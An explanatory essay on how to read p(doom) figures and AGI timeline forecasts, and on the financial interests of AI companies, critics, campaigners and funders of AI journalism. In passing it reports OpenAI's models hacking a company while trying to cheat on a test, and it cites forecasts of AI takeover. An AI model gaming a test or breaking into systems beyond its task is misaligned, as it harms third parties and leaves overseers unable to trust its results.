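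A p(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It expresses a degree of belief rather than a measured frequency. Anyone can check a weather service's 10% forecasts by counting how often rain followed them, but nobody can do that with human extinction. Someone with a p(doom) of 10% means only that the catastrophe seems about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "really just making a wild guess". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) printed that remark next to Hinton's own estimate.

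### What the best-known figures refer to

Hubinger, Hinton, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei have all given numbers between 10% and 25%, but for different events and periods.

| Who and when | Probability | Event | By when | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Risk from present models is "low" |
| Hinton, 2024 | 10% to 20% | Human extinction | Within three decades | None reported |
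| Musk, October 2024 | 10% to 20% | AI "goes bad" | Not given | None reported |
| Musk, 2025 | 20%, "maybe 10" | Humanity's annihilation | Five to ten years | None reported |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not given | 75% chance they go "really, really well" |

Musk gave almost the same odds for two different outcomes. At an investment conference in Riyadh, he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20%, according to *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). "Goes bad" could mean anything from mass unemployment to extinction. A few months later, Senator Ted Cruz asked him about the annihilation of humanity by killer robots, as Reilly paraphrased it in the Spectator, and Musk added a time frame to his estimate.

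Amodei gave his number when an interviewer asked for his p(doom), a term he said he hated. His two percentages add up to 100, leaving nothing for outcomes in between, so he was probably sorting futures into two broad kinds. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) defined p(doom) next to the quotation as the probability that AI destroys humanity, which Amodei had not said. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* linked the number to "job losses and security risks" in its headline and to AI "dooming us all" in the text.

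Hinton's number is clearer, but the reporting on it made a confusing comparison. The Irish Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* compared his 10% to 20% with an earlier 10% that the newspaper said was for "a catastrophic outcome", which may include disasters that people survive. If so, Hinton had become more worried than the comparison suggests.

Axios, reporting on the alarm over the September posts, wrote that influential figures had echoed Hubinger's position for years, then listed Hinton's, Musk's and Amodei's numbers without a time frame for any of them. Amodei's answer matches Hubinger's only if "really, really badly" means that everybody dies. The article did explain that "doom" covers several paths to catastrophe, but someone who remembers only the numbers will think four experts agree. An interview about Coxon carried by OPB, Oregon's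 public broadcaster, left out even more. The presenter spoke of a "roughly 10 percent chance" that AI could end humanity but didn't mention the decade, and a listener would have assumed that the number was Coxon's.

An estimate can change as much with its conditions as with its time horizon. Hubinger was worried about superintelligence that arises when AI builds smarter versions of itself, so his 10% already allows for the chance that nobody builds it within the forecast period. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2036, and that nothing less could kill everyone. His 10% then implies a 20% chance that superintelligence kills everyone if it arrives by that date. A reporter who compared that 20% with a colleague's overall 10% would make the two seem to disagree when their overall estimates are the same.

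### Risk per year

One way to compare probabilities with different time horizons is to convert each to the constant yearly risk that would produce it. If the risk in any year is *r*, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The total risk *P* is therefore 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ, so *r* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*).

Hubinger's 10% risk over ten years is equivalent to a constant yearly risk of 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%. The top of Hinton's range, 20% over thirty years, is equivalent to 1 − 0.8^(1/30), or about 0.74% a year, so Hubinger's estimate implies a higher yearly risk even though its headline figure is lower. If Hubinger's 10% per decade continued for thirty years, the total would be 27%, well above the top of Hinton's range. Musk's answer to Cruz implies a yearly risk between 1.05% (10% over ten years) and 4.4% (20% over five). Amodei's 25% would be 2.8% a year if he meant the next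 decade and about 0.4% if he meant the rest of the century.

The calculation assumes a constant risk, which Hubinger evidently doesn't, since he thinks today's models pose little danger. If the first five years carried no risk, each of the last five would have to carry about 2.1% for the total to reach 10%. If people learned to control superintelligence in the 2030s, the risk could then fall, and the total over thirty years might stay near 10% instead of rising to 27%. Hinton may expect most of the danger early. If 15 of his 20 percentage points applied to the first decade, he would be more worried about that decade than someone who put its risk at 10%. The percentages alone are therefore not comparable, and we can't tell from the calculation which of the two men is more worried.

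### Whether the numbers should guide anyone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers. An astronomer can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid, although nobody has observed such an impact, by using thousands of smaller impacts and some physics to work out how frequency falls with size. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither a comparable set of past events nor a reliable theory. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but for current technology rather than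 the future systems people fear.

That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people cannot tell from a forecaster's record whether they are good at estimating the probability of very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. The first is the better forecaster, but under a standard scoring rule it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent record on elections and wars while greatly exaggerating remote dangers.

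They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear it may be more likely to take up forecasting. Readers also can't necessarily infer a person's outlook from their estimate. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a p(doom) of 15% and considered herself a techno-optimist.

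The usual reply is that refusing to give a number hides a judgement without removing it. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" existential risk, which is a probability judgement without a number. They also call Khan's 15% about a thousand times too high for techno-optimism, which implies a limit near 0.015%. Words are no more exact than numbers. The former CIA analyst Richards Heuer published the percentages that 23 NATO officers attached to words such as "probable" and "unlikely", and the officers' answers varied widely.

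Numerical forecasts also show when forecasters change their minds. In mid-December 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. They raised it to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion, while some commentators were still writing that it would not happen. But those forecasters could follow troop movements and soon learned whether they were right, so the example is much better support for putting probabilities on wars than on extinction.

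Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a p(doom) adds no evidence to the reasons behind it. The risk could still be large, because an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high. They acknowledge possible underestimates in a footnote but leave them out of the discussion because, they argue, people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a principle about government, so a reader can reject it and want strict regulation while accepting everything they say about forecasting.

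In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance, and proposes asking for more than one number. For example, if you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you would estimate the chance of rolling a star at one in three. But only one of the six sides is certain to have a star, and as many as four could.

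Lohn divides an expert's confidence into evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. An expert with 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance has a p(doom) of 25%. So does an expert with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance, because the probability depends only on the ratio of the first two. The first expert knows a great deal and thinks catastrophe is a real possibility but not the likely outcome, while the second knows almost nothing. Lohn therefore suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Lohn admits that the answers would still be attempts "to quantify the unknowable", but a reporter could ask both questions in a minute, and the answers would be easier to explain to readers than a percentage.

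### Surveys and panels

Asking many people protects a reporter from relying on one unusual opinion. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on shorter-range questions) spent months trying to persuade one another, but hardly anyone changed their mind. The experts' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

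Hubinger's 10% and the experts' 3% cover very different periods. If the yearly risk is constant, 3% by 2100 is about 0.04% a year, and Hubinger's estimate implies a yearly risk roughly 27 times as high. In a related study that Lohn discusses, sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, while worried participants put it at 25%. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. If a newspaper averaged the two groups' estimates, it would report a figure that almost no participant held.

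The wording of a survey question can affect the result as much as the choice of respondents. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5%. It asked others for the probability of the same outcome arising from people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so the second median should not have been higher. Spelling out a cause probably made the danger easier to imagine. Both questions included disempowerment that people would survive, so it is inaccurate to report that AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction.

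The same survey produced an even larger gap between dates. AI Impacts asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2047. It also asked when machines could take over every occupation, and the median answer was 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so the two dates should be close. A reporter could have made AGI look near by citing the first date or remote by citing the second. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention the criticism that researchers who chose to respond may differ from those who did not.

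Even professional forecasters can misread their own questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its AI progress panel to predict how the panel would later judge events, then treated the answers as probabilities of the events themselves. If everyone is certain that a tenth of the panel will vote for "rapid progress", the forecast share is 10%, but the chance of "rapid progress" winning the vote is zero. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out the error, according to a forum discussion of the panel.

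### Dates for AGI

A predicted date for AGI also leaves out part of the forecaster's probability estimate. A forecaster who names a single year may mean the median, the year by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, or the mode, the single most likely year. Suppose someone gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and 40% later or never. The mode is 2027 and the median is 2029. A newspaper that reported the mode one year and the median the next would announce a delay even though the forecast had not changed.

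In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, saying that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Two months later, newspapers reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had pushed back his dates. The Irish Examiner's headline, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, made the revised forecast sound like a delay to a scheduled event.

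Kokotajlo had moved some of his dates, but AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says the news reports contained substantial errors. Some compared the mode of an old forecast with the median of a new one. Others attributed to Kokotajlo a forecast that used the settings of his colleague Eli Lifland, which the project's website displayed by default.

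*AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) wrongly reported that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. In *AI 2027*, the scenario he co-wrote, humanity survives in one of the two endings, and the AI kills people in 2030 in the other. The article then treated a new forecast of 2034 for superintelligence as a revised date for the end of the world.

The project has since moved its dates earlier again. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that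 work. By August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. A company with that system would choose it over the world's best human research team working without AI.

The biggest change came on 10 November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all its authors now expected the superhuman researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development substantially. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's research was moving at about twice its historical pace. They calculated that AI alone had sped up the research by 1.7 times, which had less than a 4% chance of happening even in their most aggressive model.

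A result that unlikely means the model is probably wrong, and they said so, though they could not yet explain where. This is a reason to expect AGI sooner than the old model implied, but also to be cautious about the dates they derived from a repaired version of it. METR itself would not have been surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The update's full title included neither the uncertainty nor the condition, and only the words "Looks Like" qualified its claim that the intelligence explosion "Will Happen in 2027 After All".

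In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz also listed several meanings of "timelines", including when AI gains certain abilities, when it affects the physical world, when humans can no longer change course, and when everyone dies. Other forecasters also revised their estimates. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and Paul Christiano thought AI might take over within six to twelve months. Many of these revisions followed the same METR report, so they don't independently confirm one another.

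In late November 2026, Shane Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg. Almost a year earlier, he had given it even odds by 2028. Two days after the new estimate, in a debate published by Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median for full automation was 2040. Legg and Erdil could both be right, because a system can match ordinary people without surpassing every expert. Erdil does disagree with the AI Futures Project, because he gave similar systems a lower probability by a later date.

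A much larger panel gave later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported median forecasts of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Most of the panel also had to agree that such a system existed.

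Both years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%). The chance reaches 50% later, probably in the second half of the 2050s. The expert forecast was also wide: assuming AGI arrives before 2100, it gave a 25% chance of arrival before 2039 and a 25% chance of arrival after 2065.

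The panel answered in April and May, before most of the year's surprises. Its experts expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had measured Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, about double the record when the survey opened. One software test can't refute a forecast about every office job, but the result suggests that a reporter writing in December should not present the panel's medians as the experts' current view.

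### Confident dates that failed

Forecasts of imminent machine intelligence have often been wrong. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research and later a Nobel laureate, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. In 2020 Musk told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. Five years later, the best AI agent in the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of the freelance projects to a professional standard. Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months from runaway self-improvement.

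More recently, Anthropic predicted what it calls powerful AI by early 2027, a date that is now close. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at around 6%. The post gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction but said one precise enough to test would have been better.

These failures are a good reason to distrust certainty and round numbers of years. They are weaker evidence against a forecast based on measurements, since Simon had no benchmarks to extrapolate and no AI doing part of the research. Forecasts can also underestimate the pace of progress, as the AI Futures Project's August model did. A reporter who mentions old failures should say what the new forecast is based on, whether the forecaster has been wrong before, and in which direction.

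### A headline rewritten

PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* had a better headline than most, because it included the event, the ten-year horizon and a researcher as the source. But its wording gave the chance that AI "could" kill everyone, rather than the chance that it will, and it left out how Hubinger arrived at the number and that others disagree. The missing context would add only a few lines to a story, and some of it appeared elsewhere. tbreak explained that the estimate was personal and that it had found no published Anthropic forecast with the same probability, and GDN Online noted that Hubinger had not spelled out how AI might wipe people out.

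> Anthropic researcher's personal estimate puts chance of AI killing everyone by 2036 above 10%, but others put it far lower
>
> Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, believes there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade. This is his own estimate, not the company's. He considers the risk from today's models low and is worried about future systems that improve themselves, but did not explain how they might cause extinction. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with strong records. Nobody has a reliable way to tell which of these estimates is most accurate.

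## Sources with an interest in the story

Evan Hubinger gave his estimate while his employer, Anthropic, was preparing for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock market, and some critics saw a connection. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) complained of no longer knowing whether a new AI catastrophe is "actually catastrophic or whether an IPO lurks around the corner". People ought to consider whether someone giving a warning has a financial interest in it, but the critics have interests too, as do many of the officials, campaigners and investors whom reporters quote in reply.

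### Criti-hype

Jones calls such warnings "criti-hype", a word that Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. Vinsel was writing about critics, not companies, and complained that academics, journalists and film-makers accepted the technology industry's most inflated claims and merely presented them as threats. One of his examples was *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary about social media. If a company boasts to advertisers that it can steer people's behaviour, a critic who warns the public about this power has repeated the boast without checking it. Such critics spread hype and also depend on it, because an ordinary technology would not justify such strong warnings.

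When Vice discussed the essay in a podcast episode on AI, the introduction suggested that people make such claims "when they're selling something". Jones goes further and defines criti-hype as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". This differs from Vinsel's complaint, because the critics he describes can be wrong without having a financial stake. A reporter can test Vinsel's complaint by finding out what the technology does, but testing Jones's also requires evidence of a motive.

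### How fear might sell AI

According to this argument, AI companies gain from alarm because a machine that could kill everyone must be extremely powerful, and investors and customers want powerful machines. Governments that believe in the danger will also protect the companies as national assets, or pass rules that only the largest can afford to follow. Reporters who repeat the alarm therefore advertise the companies' products for free.

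The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes a version of this argument that concerns only effects. It holds that the promise of AGI keeps money going into computing, and that warnings about existential risk often do the same by "painting AI systems as all-powerful". The warnings also feed the idea of an arms race with China, which gives the US government a reason to back American companies. AI Now introduces this effect with the word "coincidentally", so its argument doesn't require anyone to be lying. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna similarly group people who promise an AI paradise with people who predict an AI apocalypse, since both assume that enormously powerful AI is coming.

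The journalist Karl Bode thinks the industry encourages doomsday coverage on purpose. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), he wrote that tech companies had "convinced the press to hyperventilate" in September. In his view, doomsday talk exaggerates what their software can do, makes protectionist laws easier to pass, distances executives from their own bad choices, and distracts the public from less fantastic problems. He thinks news outlets benefit too, because they get clicks without having to challenge anyone powerful.

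AI Now's claim is correct if warnings raise investment, whether or not anyone intended that. Bode's claim also requires evidence of a plan, such as an internal memo, but he infers the plan from the benefits.

### Whether alarm pays

Investors have paid for the promise of AGI, as OpenAI's 2025 fundraising showed. In *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, d'Ancona (2026) set the company's talk of averting an apocalypse beside its "trillion-dollar IPO". But the warnings may not have caused the high valuation, and Anthropic's fast-growing revenue would attract investors anyway. None of these critics compares a company that warns with an equally capable one that does not, or what investors paid before and after a warning, and it would take a comparison like that to show that fear increased what investors paid.

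Companies can also advertise the power of their products without warning that they are dangerous. Amodei has written about AI that cures diseases, and Brockman and Huang announced that AGI had arrived. Such claims make the product sound just as impressive as warnings do, without giving people a reason to ban it.

Warning about AI's dangers can hurt the company that does it, since a government that considers a product too dangerous to export can block its sale abroad. The US government put export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models and lifted them after the company added safeguards, the Washington Examiner noted alongside *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). In September, Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. President Trump largely dismissed such concerns as fearmongering, according to *What you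 need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026). Twelve days after Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, published an essay calling for slower releases, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that people around the president were attacking Amodei as the face of AI "doomerism".

The warnings may not be the only cause of Anthropic's trouble in Washington. Fortune traced an earlier clash with the government to the company's failure to court the administration as its rivals had. Mark Zuckerberg gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and Meta hired a former Trump adviser to lead its AI policy, while Anthropic made no similar hire.

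The claim about favourable rules is more convincing. Suppose a law costs every developer $50 million a year in testing and paperwork. A company with $50 billion in revenue would hardly notice, but a start-up with $50 million in revenue would close. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit in this way. In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Doescher (2026) argued that Anthropic needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Amodei also gave $1 million to a super PAC (a political group that can spend without limit on elections) that campaigns for AI safeguards.

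A sincere person might well make the same donation, so it does not prove his motive. Reporters can learn more by reading the rule a company supports. A licence that every developer has to buy protects the largest companies, whereas a rule that applies only above a certain size burdens only them. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. It would be odd for a fast-growing company to want such a ban, although it would also stop competitors from catching up.

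Other parts of the industry do not think alarm is good for business. Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by technology investors, campaigns against strict AI regulation and pays for a group called Build American AI, whose director complained to the New York Post about a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism". OpenAI said it had no corporate affiliation with either group and had given them no money, Obsolete reported, though Brockman has personally funded the super PAC. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, and the White House adviser David Sacks questioned the motives of people who campaign for AI safety. They alleged that some advocates served themselves or billionaires behind the scenes, according to Zeff (2025) in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. Kwon would have had little reason to discredit people spreading fear of AI if that fear reliably sold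 it.

Fear of AI might still help an individual company that wants a reputation for caution. After Anthropic weakened one of its main safety commitments as competition grew, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said the company had used a "veneer of safety" to market itself and was dropping it. If she is right, Anthropic valued that reputation, but less than the freedom to keep up with its rivals.

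### Who was worried first

Sam Altman and OpenAI began warning about the danger before OpenAI had shares to sell, which is evidence against the claim that executives invented it to sell shares. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was announced, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In its launch announcement that December, which AI Now quotes as an example of hype, OpenAI described the potential benefits of human-level AI and added that "it's equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society". OpenAI was then a non-profit with no product.

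Coxon's history supports the same conclusion. If Goertzel is right that Coxon feared AGI long before working on it, Coxon did not acquire the fear to promote an employer.

Still, people can hold a belief early and exaggerate it later. Even a new non-profit has a motive to exaggerate, because it needs donors and researchers, and the chance to save humanity is a good reason to give money or join. People who expect AI to be powerful are more likely to start AI companies, so the founders' agreement with one another is weak evidence that they are right. Their early statements are good evidence that they didn't invent the danger, but don't help much in judging whether they now overstate it.

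### What a motive can show

A warning may still be true when its source profits from it, as when a plumber who would be paid for the repair says a pipe is about to burst. The motive affects only how strongly the source's word counts as evidence, and a simple calculation shows by how much.

Suppose a reader thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real before a company warns about it. If warnings are so profitable that the company would issue one with 90% probability whether or not the danger was real, the warning carries no information, and the reader should stay at 10%. But suppose the warning is costly, so the company would issue it with 60% probability if the danger was real and only 10% if it was not. The warning is then six times as likely if the danger is real, so the reader's odds should rise from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40%.

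A company's profit motive can make its warning worthless as evidence of danger. The warning would be evidence of safety only if the company were more likely to warn when the danger was imaginary than when it was real.

The second company made what lawyers call a statement against interest. American courts normally exclude hearsay, but they admit some statements that would cost the speaker money or expose the speaker to prosecution, on the theory that people seldom say such things unless they believe them. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is closer to a statement against interest than his percentage is, because the admission concerns a gap in his own team's work, while the percentage may suggest a powerful product. Likewise, a bank choosing an AI supplier is unlikely to be reassured by news that OpenAI's models hacked a company while trying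 to cheat on a test.

Such statements have limits as evidence. The calculation assumed that the company knew whether the danger was real, but nobody knows this about the danger of extinction, so even a warning that goes against the speaker's interests mainly shows what the speaker believes. An admission is weaker evidence if the news was likely to come out anyway, as it probably was once a break-in had affected another company. The sacrifice may also be partial, as with Coxon, who kept his equity in OpenAI.

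A statement can go against one of a source's interests and serve another. On 25 September 2026, the Reuters article *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy* (Brock, 2026) covered criticism of the industry by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. The headline made him seem to be speaking against his own investment, which would make the criticism unusually credible. He has also given money to the super PAC Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, and a reader who knew only about that donation would have found his remarks entirely predictable.

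### Campaigners, sceptics and officials

Campaign groups depend on donations and attention, which are easier to attract when the danger seems larger. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that AI safety groups were backing videos by online influencers. Ben Cumming, head of communications at the Future of Life Institute, was pleased that figures as politically far apart as Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". The newspaper added that these new allies did not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

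Humans First, a campaign group aimed at Trump's supporters, faced a similar question in May. More than 60 people loyal to the president signed its letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* described effective altruists' role in starting the group and reported that some Trump allies wondered whether it was "astroturf", a campaign that wealthy interests disguise as a popular movement. The signatories may have been sincere regardless of where the money came from, and readers could use information about both their sincerity and the funding.

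Claims about campaigners' money also need checking. The New York Post reported that a network of donors around Coefficient Giving, a foundation that supports AI safety work, had already spent $5.9 billion. The article took this figure from a report by the conservative Bull Moose Project and presented it as evidence that "doomers" were spending a fortune. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the article deceptive. Coefficient Giving also funds work on global health and farm animals, so its total giving does not measure spending on AI warnings.

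Authors on both sides of the question have an interest in it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares sell the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bender and Hanna sell one that calls AI a con. Bode opened his essay with a request for paid subscriptions. His readers pay for distrust of technology companies, so he has little to gain from finding that a warning was sound. He dismissively wrote that Coxon's main concern was that software had "gone sentient", although Coxon's thread was about what AI might do by the end of the decade. That does not make Bode wrong about how little evidence the thread contained.

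Jones wrote for a group that asks for donations and organises marches against AI. Unlike Bode, he conceded that AI might help to build bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure. His argument, which does not depend on any claim about people's motives, was that endless predictions of apocalypse make such risks harder to take seriously.

Reporters rarely describe officials as interested parties, but a president who has promised that American companies will win the race with China has a reason to call warnings fearmongering. Owners of news outlets have interests too. *The Complicated Relationship Between Journalism Funding and Tech*, from the Pulitzer Center, a funder of investigative reporting, cites Washington Post opinion pieces that supported building more data centres. The newspaper often failed to disclose clearly that its owner, Jeff Bezos, is the largest shareholder of Amazon, one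 of the world's main data centre operators.

### Who pays for AI journalism

Many newsrooms can no longer afford specialist reporters, and people with views about AI have offered to pay for such reporters. In September 2026 OpenAI added $10 million, half of it in credits for its own products, to the Lenfest Institute's AI fellowship programme for newsrooms (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). The institute owns The Philadelphia Inquirer.

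The biggest dispute concerns the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit founded in 2022. It trains reporters for three months and then pays them to work in a newsroom for nine, on salaries of $75,000 to $135,000, according to its *Fellowship* page. Hosts have included CBS News, Time and MIT Technology Review. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, records about $26 million in funding since 2022. Coefficient Giving, which manages the fortunes of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave 89% of it, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave 8%.

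On 17 September 2026, nine days after Coxon's thread, the conservative Washington Examiner accused "allies" of Anthropic of backing supposedly independent groups that warn about AI, and included Tarbell's fellowships in the charge (Crozier, 2026, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*). The accusation has some basis, because Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic. But "allies" is a loose word, since Tarbell has also taken money from the Future of Life Institute, whose 2023 call for a pause applied to Anthropic too.

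The Washington Examiner had made a longer case in late 2025, in *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Its reporters reviewed articles by that year's 16 Tarbell fellows and found AI safety and regulation among the most frequent topics. But many of the stories they listed had little to do with extinction. They covered chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, biased models and the energy use of data centres, which critics of extinction warnings also want the press to cover. The Examiner did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters, so it could not show that Tarbell's money had changed their coverage.

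Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, replied to that article that fellows and their newsrooms "maintain complete autonomy from Tarbell". The center says it has two firewalls, one between its donors and its work and another between itself and the newsrooms. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the center names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support.

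The request for disclosure has not always been enough. In 2025, NBC News published a story about OpenAI's legal threats against non-profits that had criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI complained to NBC that Tarbell was paying the reporter and that the institute helped to fund Tarbell. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reported that NBC then quietly added a note to the article. OpenAI had not disputed the reporting, and Crosson called it "telling" that the company had objected to the funding instead. He was right that the funding did not make the story false. But NBC should have published the note with the story, since one of the organisations in it was indirectly paying the reporter.

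Tani found that Tarbell fellows had produced scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic, but still advised editors to think twice about reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. He also disclosed that Semafor, his employer, had briefly hosted a fellow.

A firewall stops a donor from changing a story, but the donor can still decide which subjects get a full-time reporter, and that decision can set the agenda even if every article is fair. Tarbell has its own view of advanced AI. In its appeal for donations on Manifund, it wrote that the technology could arrive in 5 to 20 years and might pose risks including "loss of control from misaligned AI systems", and it listed "shaping the broader media conversation on AI" among its achievements.

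The center's influence is about to grow. Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that it has a new fund for whole newsrooms and programmes. Roush (2026) listed the first two grants in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*: $250,000 for NPR's "Power and Influence" team and $480,000 for "Machine Gods", a show by Casey Newton and Kevin Roose. Roose was already warning about AGI in 2025. Tarbell does not have to tell him what to say, because a funder can get the coverage it hopes for by choosing journalists who already agree with it.

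Funders on the other side can do the same. The Pulitzer Center said in *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, its September 2026 announcement of its own AI fellows, that large technology companies were "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". Its nine fellows get up to $25,000 each to investigate data centres, surveillance and governments' use of AI. A reader who distrusts Tarbell's fellows because of their funder's opinions should also distrust the Pulitzer Center's, or judge both groups by what they publish.

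### What to tell readers

Readers need to know about any interest that bears on a source's claim, including one that would favor the opposite claim. When a story quotes Hubinger, it is enough to say in a clause that he leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is preparing to list its shares. A story that quotes Lonsdale needs to mention both the investment in Anthropic and the donation to a super PAC that opposes strict regulation, because either fact alone is misleading. A Tarbell fellow's story about the Future of Life Institute should mention the funding near the top, while the same reporter's story about a chip factory might need only a line at the end.

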